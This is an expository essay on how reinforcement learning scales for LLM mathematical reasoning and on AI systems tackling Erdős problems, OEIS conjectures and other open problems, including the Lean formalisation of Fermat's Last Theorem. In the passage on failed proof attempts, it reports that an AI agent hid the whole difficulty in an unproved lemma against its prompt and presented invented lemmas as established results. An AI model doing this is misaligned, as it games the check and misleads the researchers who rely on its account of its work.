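With a reliable grader, a developer can keep training a model through reinforcement learning (RL) after the written solutions run out. How far this can improve the model depends on how fast its score rises with the computing power used for RL, which researchers began to measure systematically in late 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL without human solutions, using about 100,000 GPU-hours. That was only 3.75 per cent of what pretraining had taken, so developers had room to use far more.

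Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who wrote *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, and set aside another 1,000 problems from the same collection. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of the 1,000. The share of correct attempts, R, followed this curve as the computing power C increased:

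R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the model's score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing power that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Researchers call it the log-sigmoid law because the curve is S-shaped when computing power, C, is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a model starts at R₀ = 0.2, the ceiling A is 0.8 and C_mid is 100:

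| Computing power C | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.320 | 0.235 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 400 | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| 1,600 | 0.765 | 0.798 |
| 6,400 | 0.791 | 0.800 |

With B = 1, raising C from 100 to 400 adds 18 points, raising it from 400 to 1,600 adds 8.5, and raising it from 1,600 to 6,400 adds less than 3.

Pretraining also has a limit but approaches it much more slowly, since halving the data term of the loss takes about 6.7 times as much text. On the RL curve, once computing power C is well past C_mid, doubling it halves the remaining gap if B is 1 and quarters it if B is 2. Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for their best recipe, so most of the gain came early and the curve then flattened.

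The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 predicted that the score would level off at 64.5 per cent, and it levelled off near 65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the team left the first 5,000 GPU-hours out of the fits, the power law's predicted ceiling dropped to 74 per cent, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5.

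The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as on the problems. In one version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Letting the model reason for longer also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computing power. A ceiling measured for one recipe therefore doesn't establish a limit on RL in general.

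### Straight lines and S-curves

Few developers train long enough to see a ceiling, and over a short run a simpler formula works about as well:

R(C) = R₀ + B × log(C / C_ref)

In this log-linear law, B is the slope and C_ref is the point where the line crosses the starting score. Each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points, so the law has no ceiling and must eventually fail. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's open Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of the Qwen runs.

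Their fitted constants for the 2024 AIME give these predictions:

| Training steps | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (end of the fitted data) | 33.7% | 33.8% |
| 350 | 36.0% | 38.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 51.9% |

At 200 steps, where the model scored 33.1 per cent, the straight-line and S-curve laws give almost the same prediction. At ten times as many steps, their predictions differ by 14 points. Cheng and colleagues continued training to 350 steps, using nearly twice the original computing power. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. A second Qwen model, trained on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems, levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both laws predicted mathematics scores well up to this point, but were less reliable for coding and planning tests.

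A third formula fits other experiments. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that the failure rate on 500 unseen problems fell as a power of the computing power, with an exponent that grew with model size:

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀ / N)

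N is the number of parameters. In one fit, K is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion, which gives an exponent of about 0.11 for the largest model and 0.05 for one with 7 billion parameters. To halve its failure rate, the largest model would need about 430 times as much computing power, and even an infinitely large model would need about 170 times as much.

Under this law, the failure rate can fall to zero, whereas scores in the longer runs reach a ceiling. The two results may be compatible, because the experiments cover different stretches of training and an S-curve can look like a power law over part of its length. Tan and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped formula with a ceiling to the same runs, and it predicted the later scores well from the first 30 per cent of training.

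The longest successful extrapolations come from video games, where a program generates as many new levels as the model can play. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, fitted curves to small training runs in two games, and the curves accurately predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computing power. They measured skill in Elo points, a chess rating scale based on win rates. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, enough to beat the earlier version on about four levels in five.

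Even so, Zheng and colleagues doubt that such laws exist for every task. In one of the games, the best model size did not always grow with computing power, although the long-run trend was smooth. Unlike in these games, it also takes work in mathematics to produce new problems of the right difficulty.

### How many problems practice requires

Computing power and data usually grow together in pretraining, but in RL developers can increase one without the other. Khatri and colleagues increased computing power by training on the same 52,000 problems repeatedly. One pass took about 1,000 steps in their standard set-up, and the longest run had 7,400 steps with larger batches, so the model went through the collection at least seven times. Dropping problems that the model already solved in at least 90 per cent of its attempts raised the ceiling on its performance.

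Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of practice fixed and varied the number of different problems. Repeating a smaller set up to 25 times worked about as well as using new problems throughout, but repeating one 100 times led to overfitting, where a model does well on its training problems at the expense of others. If the total were 50,000 problems, 25 repeats would mean 2,000 different problems and 100 repeats would mean 500. Written text loses much of its value after far fewer repeats.

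Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to a single problem, which asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen pretrained on mathematics, made 1,024 attempts at the problem in every training step. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to about 74 per cent, as it did when the model was trained on 1,209 problems instead.

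The team repeated the experiment with other models and larger sets. The scores for the two Qwen models are averages over six mathematics tests. The last column gives the score on just one of the six, a set of olympiad problems, for a model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

| Training problems | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions |
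|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 22.4% | 30.2% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 40.2% | 39.3% |
| 4 | | 42.5% | 40.9% |
| 16 | | 42.5% | 42.4% |
| 1,209 | 35.9% | 42.8% | 46.5% |
| 7,500 | 36.7% | | |

The sail problem can't have taught the Qwen model much mathematics. Before training, the model could already do every step except the last, taking the cube root of 2,048, where its answers varied. The dataset gives 12.8 as the answer, but the cube root is about 12.7.

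Much of the gain did not depend on rewarding correct answers. Before training, the model sometimes failed to give a final answer. It responded to one test equation by copying the question and then repeating the word "Highlight". When Wang and colleagues replaced the intended answer, 12.8, with a number that the model never produced, no attempt earned a reward, but the score on MATH-500 still rose to 64.4 per cent. The training formula includes a term that favours varied output, and this term alone got the model to finish more of its solutions. Rewarding the intended answer raised the score to 74.8 per cent, so it accounted for about 10 of the 39 points gained.

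The model that had already learned to reason at length had fewer such faults to fix, and the number of training problems mattered more for it. It scored 7 points higher with 1,209 problems than with one. This is a single model on a single test, but it suggests that the striking results with one example are weak evidence about strong models, which have already made the easy gains.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects worked better than any single existing one. The content of the training problems also mattered in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. When they added the 5,000 coding problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems, the Qwen model scored 46.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME after 200 steps, compared with 33.1 per cent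 without them. They trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

None of these teams compared, say, 50,000 problems with 5 million while holding computing power fixed at a high level, so it is unknown whether more problems would have raised the 65 per cent ceiling. The results suggest that a few thousand varied problems can support a lot of training if the model sometimes solves them, which fits Nvidia's use of only 9,597 problems for Nemotron.

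### New reasoning or old reasoning used more often

If one problem can raise a model's score so much, RL may mostly be making the model use abilities it already had, as Yue and colleagues argued in 2025. They found that a model usually solves more problems on its first try after RL, but that the model without RL catches up or overtakes it when both get many tries. In contrast, Liu and colleagues trained for much longer and reported the same year that RL increased the range of problems the model could solve.

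Cheng and colleagues observed both effects in the same model. They had Qwen attempt each problem 1,024 times before and after RL on mathematics, and counted the problems it solved at least once. BoxNet is a task from a collection of reasoning puzzles.

| Attempts per problem | 2024 AIME, before RL | 2024 AIME, after RL | BoxNet, before RL | BoxNet, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 3.8% | 9.9% |
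| 16 | 51.4% | 67.2% | 17.9% | 28.7% |
| 256 | 75.9% | 78.9% | 30.1% | 40.5% |
| 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

RL can raise the first-try score while shrinking the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and RL raises the solve rate per try from 10 to 60 per cent on the first but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.01 per cent on the second. The average first-try score rises from about 5 to 30 per cent. With 1,024 tries, the model almost certainly solves the first problem both before and after RL, but its chance of solving the second falls from 95 to 10 per cent, so the average falls from about 98 to 55 per cent.

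The drop on the AIME is weak evidence, however, because it comes from only two of the 30 problems. Before RL, the model solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, and afterwards it solved neither. On the 2025 AIME, the range grew by two problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. So a single correct answer in 1,024 attempts may involve no reasoning.

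Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort solutions to 240 problems by method, with 16 solutions per problem from before RL and 16 from after. The average number of different methods per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the solutions written after RL used a method absent from the 16 earlier ones. In one programming problem, all 16 earlier solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a much faster binary search.

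A model that never uses a method in 16 samples may still use it once in a thousand. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model that picks a strategy and then carries it out, that RL can widen or narrow the range of solved problems just by changing how often the model picks each strategy. A wider range therefore does not prove that RL has taught the model a new strategy.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) studied the question in chess, where a program can check every move and the researchers controlled all the training data. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also led the model to play correct moves that it had almost never played before, but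 it reinforced some wrong moves too.

For a developer, whether an ability is rare or new may matter less than how many attempts it takes to find it. If a model uses a correct method once in a million attempts, RL with 16 attempts per problem will almost never sample it or strengthen it. If pretraining has made the method a little more common, RL can sample it and strengthen it.

The chess experiments support this view. Across models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after the same amount of RL. Scores also rose faster during RL for models pretrained on more games, and each doubling of the pretraining data steepened the RL curve by about the same amount. When Shen and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster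 gains during RL.

A shortage of text on research mathematics would therefore also reduce what developers gain from RL, even with unlimited problems and a perfect grader. But as total computing power grew, the best share for RL also rose, from 5 to 32 per cent for the chess model with 20 million parameters. This favours RL for developers who have already used most of the available text, though the result may not carry over to proofs, which have far more possible next lines than chess has possible moves.

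### Computing power spent on each problem

The table of repeated attempts also shows the gains from test-time compute. After RL, the share of AIME problems that Qwen solved at least once rose by 21 points between one attempt and four, and by 13 between four and 16. The last two fourfold increases in attempts added only 4 to 5 points each. These gains depend on a grader or checker that can recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones.

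Problems that require more steps are harder to solve by repeated attempts. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding a list of up to 500 numbers. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list, and each doubling of the parameters multiplied the length a model could handle by about 1.6.

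The table applies their fitted constants to repeated attempts, on the assumption that a model always gets very short sums right and never gets a long one right by guessing.

| Numbers to add | Chance of success, 1.5 billion parameters | Average attempts needed | Chance of success, 70 billion parameters | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 7 | 87% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 44 | 76% | 1.3 |
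| 200 | 0.05% | about 2,000 | 58% | 1.7 |

Doubling the length of the task squares the small model's chance of success, so the number of attempts needed soon becomes impractical. A larger model does much better, but each token takes more compute to produce, and Laber and colleagues found that correct answers from large and small models were about equally long.

Adding numbers is very different from proving theorems, and the models in this experiment date from early 2025. But a proof with many steps can likewise fail at any of them. This helps explain why scores usually rise by a fixed number of points each time test-time compute is multiplied by a given factor, as they did for AlphaProof and Seed-Prover 1.5.

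Checking intermediate results weakens this limit. If the small model splits a sum of 200 numbers into four sums of 50 and a program checks each one, it needs about 28 attempts for the four parts instead of about 2,000 for the whole. Formal provers that work lemma by lemma can gain in the same way if they find lemmas that make the theorem easier.

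## Formal proof search on 353 open Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved questions, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues more than 1,200 of them online, and an open-source project has written some of them in Lean. In early 2026, Google DeepMind ran a system called AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Lean statements then available. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports that the system settled nine of them, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

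None of the 353 problems had a known published solution. Unlike competition problems, they can therefore be used to test whether a formal checker can make up for missing examples on research problems.

### Writing, checking and trying again

The system receives each problem as a Lean file containing the statement and, in place of a proof, the word "sorry". This Lean command closes any goal without proving it, so a file with gaps still compiles. The agent may edit only marked parts of the file, and it succeeds when the proof compiles with no "sorry" left. For a yes-or-no question, it also chooses the answer. Another program then checks that the agent has not changed the statement or added an axiom.

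The basic agent runs a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a loop. The model reasons about the problem and replaces a few lines of the Lean file, and Lean compiles the result. If Lean reports an error, the model uses the message to try again. When a session ends with gaps still in the file, the model adds a comment with its findings, and the next session starts from that file. Many copies of this loop run independently.

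DeepMind's strongest agent lets the copies send individual gaps to AlphaProof, which may return a proof or a disproof. The copies also share a store of partial proofs. Lean doesn't measure how close each one is to completion, so a cheaper model ranks them seven at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns the rankings into Elo ratings. It chooses the next one to work on with a rule like the one in AlphaProof's search, which favours both highly rated partial proofs and ones it has rarely tried.

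Problem 125 shows how the parts work together. The question is whether the sums a + b make up a positive share of all whole numbers, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). In one session, Gemini set the answer to "no" and divided the proof into four lemmas, of which AlphaProof proved three. Gemini flagged the fourth as too large a step and split it into three smaller lemmas, using the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4, so that gaps in the two lists line up. AlphaProof then proved all three.

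### What the nine results were

The nine statements come from seven problems, because DeepMind counted parts and variants separately. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) considers four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

| Problem | Subject | Statements settled | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | sets in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones | 2 | open, with two of three parts settled |
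| 26 | density of shifted sets of numbers | 1 | resolved through a variant |
| 125 | sums of numbers with restricted digits | 1 | resolved |
| 138 | equally spaced numbers of one colour | 1 | open, with only a variant settled |
| 152 | sets in which every pair has a different sum | 1 | resolved |
| 741 | splitting a set of numbers into two parts | 2 | marked solved, but one part depends on interpretation |
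| 846 | sets of points with no three on a line | 1 | resolved |

The first result on Problem 12, which dates from 1970, combines well-known techniques. The agent had to build an infinite set in which no number divides the sum of two larger members, and which has at least a fixed fraction of √N members up to every large N. It used widely separated blocks of numbers, with all the numbers in a block within about 10 per cent of each other. Suppose that a number a in the set divides b + c, where b and c are larger members:

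- If all three are in one block, b + c is between 1.8 and 2.2 times a, so it must be exactly 2a. That puts a midway between b and c. The agent ruled this out by spacing the numbers in each block like 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13 and so on, a sequence with no three equally spaced terms.
- If b or c is in a later block, remainders rule it out. Each block has its own odd prime, which divides every number in that block and leaves a remainder of 1 with every number in later blocks. Dividing b + c by the prime for a's block therefore leaves 1 or 2, but dividing any multiple of a leaves 0.

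Several earlier papers had studied this problem. The proof solves it with old techniques, even though nobody had a similar solved problem to copy.

The cost of a few hundred dollars covers only the successful runs. DeepMind gives no total for the 344 failures, each of which could run for up to 3,000 sessions. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the search would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per statement settled.

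DeepMind also tried the system on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists sequences of whole numbers and unproved observations about them. From 2,649 conjectures, Gemini picked 500 that seemed interesting, suitable for automated proof and not famous, and translated them into Lean. DeepMind dropped eight for technical reasons. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the first few terms of the Lean sequence were right, to guard against mistranslation. It proved 44 of the remaining 492 conjectures, or 9 per cent.

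### What formal feedback contributed

When DeepMind ran the basic agent on the nine Erdős statements that the strongest agent had already solved, the basic agent solved all of them. The strongest agent was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138 but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Because the comparison covers only those nine statements, it can't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344. Tsoukalas and colleagues had chosen the complicated design because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the experiment, but general models later improved.

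Feedback from Lean did not make up for a weaker model. DeepMind ran two smaller Gemini models in the basic loop, with 100 parallel copies and 24 hours per problem, and neither solved any of the nine. AlphaProof by itself also solved none, with about 64 TPU-hours per problem. To save computing power for Gemini, Tsoukalas and colleagues left out the training on variants that AlphaProof had used for the 2024 Olympiad.

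In this experiment, Gemini received Lean's error messages in its prompt, but its parameters stayed the same. AlphaProof had learned from Lean's feedback earlier, but the basic agent didn't use AlphaProof. The paper doesn't describe Gemini's training, so the results can't show how much of its skill came from formal proofs. They do show that, for some unsolved problems, a strong general model can propose enough different arguments for a checker to identify a correct one. The model needs broad mathematical knowledge for this, but no solved example of the same problem.

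In the most promising failed attempts that DeepMind examined, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in different words, even when the prompt told it not to. It also relied on lemmas that it called established results but that the researchers found it had invented. Lean treats both as gaps. A model grader might have accepted them, and without Lean a mathematician would have had to find them. Experts had to evaluate the candidate solutions from Google's Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary language and solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

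Later results strengthened the case for simple agents. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave newer general models the same 492 conjectures and only a command line, a text editor and a tool that displayed the remaining budget. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30 per cent) with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Its average cost per solved conjecture was about $10, similar to that of AlphaProof Nexus. Solve rates rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau up to $200.

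Adamczewski also gave the agents an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, which did not raise their scores. This may be weak evidence about harder problems, because few papers discuss the conjectures tested. For 47 per cent of them, the OEIS entry lists no references or links.

### Misstated problems

Misstated problems did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but in a test on open problems they can produce false successes.

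The word "density" caused trouble in Problems 125 and 741. The density of a set is the value that its share of the numbers up to N approaches as N grows, but for some sets this share never settles. For example, 111 of the numbers up to 999 (11 per cent) begin with the digit 1, as do 1,111 of the numbers up to 1,999 (56 per cent). The share keeps swinging between these values as N grows, so this set has a lower density of 11 per cent and an upper density of 56 per cent, but no ordinary density.

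The agent first settled both problems for ordinary density. After the experts clarified the questions, it settled Problem 125 for lower density and proved the first part of Problem 741 for upper density. It had disproved the same claim for ordinary density, so the answer to Problem 741 depends on the definition. The lower-density version is still open, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.

Such errors are common even in carefully reviewed collections. The project that supplied the Erdős statements, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), has grown to 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open research problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misstatements, at least 83 per cent of which were errors in translating the question into Lean. In other cases, the published question left out a condition or did not say what its author meant. Automated provers are now one of the project's main ways of finding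 mistakes, since an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof usually means the problem was misstated.

Adamczewski did not recheck the OEIS translations, so some of the 147 successes may be for misstated conjectures. A stricter checker rejected submissions to five conjectures with defective Lean statements but accepted two proofs that the original checker had not finished checking, leaving 144 successes.

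### How typical the solved problems were

Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the example of Erdős Problem 397, which AI appeared to solve in January 2026 but which turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Problem 728 was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. A public register of AI work on Erdős problems has more entries for literature search than for AI working alone, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). DeepMind reviewed its 44 OEIS proofs and found that the conjectures had not been proved before.

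Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques, though a few of the problems were famous. The 353 statements were a biased sample, because volunteers tend to translate problems that are easy to state in Lean. For a harder test, Bloom selected 68 conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours.

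| Test | System | Statements tried | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | 44 (9%) |
| OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8, $50 each | 492 | 147 (30%) |
| Random sample of the OEIS conjectures | Claude Fable 5, $200 each | 100 | 44 (44%) |
| All Erdős statements in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
| Erdős conjectures that Bloom selected | GPT-6 Astra, $300 each | 68 | 2 (3%) |
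| Erdős conjectures that Bloom selected | four other models, $300 each | 68 | 0 |

With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One was Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of members has a different sum. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and GPT-6 Astra proved that it need not be. Another 56 conjectures each had two to five completed attempts, none of which succeeded.

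These success rates are low, but no problem in the hardest test had a known solution. Most successes came from number theory and combinatorics, where questions can be stated with short definitions. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that their agents do best where mathlib is mature and problems break into manageable parts, and that they are less able to solve problems that require extensive new theory.

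### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

AI has progressed faster at translating known proofs into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a project, funded for five years, to translate a proof into Lean.

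In August 2026, a team of Claude agents finished the work in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as mathlib contains, and generated about six billion tokens. That is roughly 460 tokens per line of the finished proof. The agents used a general-purpose research model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1.

The agents first tried to collaborate without a shared plan, and soon lost track of what the others had done. The successful run used Prove2Me, a Columbia University group's platform that maps theorem statements and the links between them. An agent could choose an unproved statement from the map, prove it, and make it available to the rest. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones.

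According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes suggested which part to do next. The agents did build on human work, following a published account of Wiles's argument, using mathlib throughout, and adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and another Lean project.

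In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard reports that he compiled the code and confirmed the result with an independent checker. The code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib on a 96-core machine. He says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the work, since it closely follows the early literature, but he considers it important because it shows that machines can now translate thousands of pages of difficult mathematics.

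### Machine-written proofs as training data

Cheap translation of proofs into formal language weakens one part of the data argument, the claim that formal proofs are scarce. The Fermat proof has about 10.5 million lines without automatically generated boilerplate. At an average of 40 characters per line, that would be about 420 megabytes, so one project would have produced nearly as much formal text in 11 days as the whole Proof Pile, the 500-megabyte collection that Yang and colleagues cited. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas, while mathlib has about 285,000 theorems.

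Translation also supplies definitions. AlphaProof and other provers could not work in much of modern mathematics because the definitions they needed had not been formalised. The Fermat agents formalised parts of algebra, geometry and number theory that mathlib lacked, and Buzzard considers the result robust enough for others to build on. But the agents proved several deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument required, and Anthropic says the code is not yet ready to be added to mathlib. A model may also learn less from thousands of lemmas about one argument than from the same number from different fields.

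Smaller projects translate new research into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that takes a paper's source file and a list of its main theorems and produces a complete Lean proof. The system translated all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of Lean containing 302 lemmas and theorems. AI had helped find the original proofs in both papers. A developer could therefore use one model to find a proof and another to translate it, then train a later model on the checked result.

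The supply of formal proofs still depends on a person or model finding the proofs first. Translating every mathematics paper on arXiv into Lean would greatly increase the amount of formal text but add no new techniques. It might make the papers better training material, because Lean requires the steps that authors leave out. It would not recover the failed attempts that preceded a proof, although the agents' logs contain many failed attempts.

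Anthropic's announcement reports no experiment that trained a model on the Fermat proof, so it does not show how useful the proof is as training data. The small gains from *Alchemy*'s 57-fold expansion of mathlib suggest caution about relying on volume alone.

Training on newly solved problems also makes them useless for testing. Adamczewski points out that a published proof of an open conjecture may enter the next model's training data, and that model could then repeat the proof without finding it. He proposes dropping conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest.

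## General-purpose models on famous open problems in 2026

Most of the Erdős problems that AI solved in the formal experiments were obscure. During 2026, general-purpose models also settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) uses Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025 the count was about three a year, none with AI. For 2026 it was 13 by the end of November, all with AI, although three were not yet on the Wikipedia page and one is a proposed theory of quantum gravity.

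No developer could have put the solutions to these problems into a model's training data, because nobody had found them. The six results that bear most directly on the scarcity argument are these:

| Month | Result | Problems tried | Computing power for the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | | |
| June | Best system solves six or seven problems in the second First Proof test | 10 | |
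| August | Results on ten long-open problems | not disclosed | about $2,000 in total |
| September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | six Millennium Prize Problems and a few others | about 130 billion output tokens |
| October | Results on 372 open problems | about 4,000 | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro each |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | | |

### Unit distances and the First Proof test

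In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, every point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. With a spacing of one-fifth, it has 12, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4², so two points are one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a grid line, or three steps in one direction and four in the other. Erdős used finer grids, in which the square of the unit length, measured in grid steps, is a sum of two squares in many ways, and the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

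On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements that break this limit. The model built a grid with special symmetries in a higher-dimensional space and then flattened it onto the plane (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper that confirmed the result and gave a shorter version of the proof. Will Sawin soon improved on the model's construction.

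First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, fixes its problems in advance, whereas a company announcing a solved problem can choose which one to announce. For the pilot round in February, mathematicians picked ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and entrants had a week to work on them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the entrants' systems solved over half, with varying amounts of human help.

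In the second round, the organisers paid experts to grade the answers and allowed only publicly available models (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). A proof passed if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, which left some answers on the borderline. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but let it consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. Each problem already had a human solution, so the test could not include any that were beyond human mathematicians.

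### Ten results in August

On 1 August, OpenAI announced results on ten problems from fields including group theory, coding theory, quantum complexity and high-dimensional geometry. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens at about $2,000. Staff then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each proof into Lean.

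One of the ten is about Ramsey numbers. Suppose someone draws a coloured line between every pair of points in a set. Two colours are enough to avoid a one-coloured triangle on five points, by making the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue, but not on six. The model showed that as the number of colours k increases, the number of points needed to force a one-coloured triangle grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power k.

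The $2,000 does not include failed attempts. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had tried. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that there were others and that the model had not solved a Millennium Prize Problem. He added that the computing power spent on each problem was far below the limit, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report *突发！OpenAI下一代AI攻克10项菲尔兹奖级难题* (2026).

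### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

Five weeks later, OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. A simple equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, its value at time t is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, works against such growth.

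The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B claim that flows stay smooth, and versions C and D claim that they can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's system proved C and D. It is easy to write down a flow that breaks down and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force normally becomes infinite too, which the problem does not allow. In the system's solution, a vortex spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up. Several terms in the equations grow without bound, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

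OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search in unusual detail. The company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, researchers set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

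Agents in each group could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nobody knew whether smoothness or breakdown was correct, so OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to different groups. DeepMind had dealt with similar uncertainty by training AlphaProof to attempt both a proof and a disproof.

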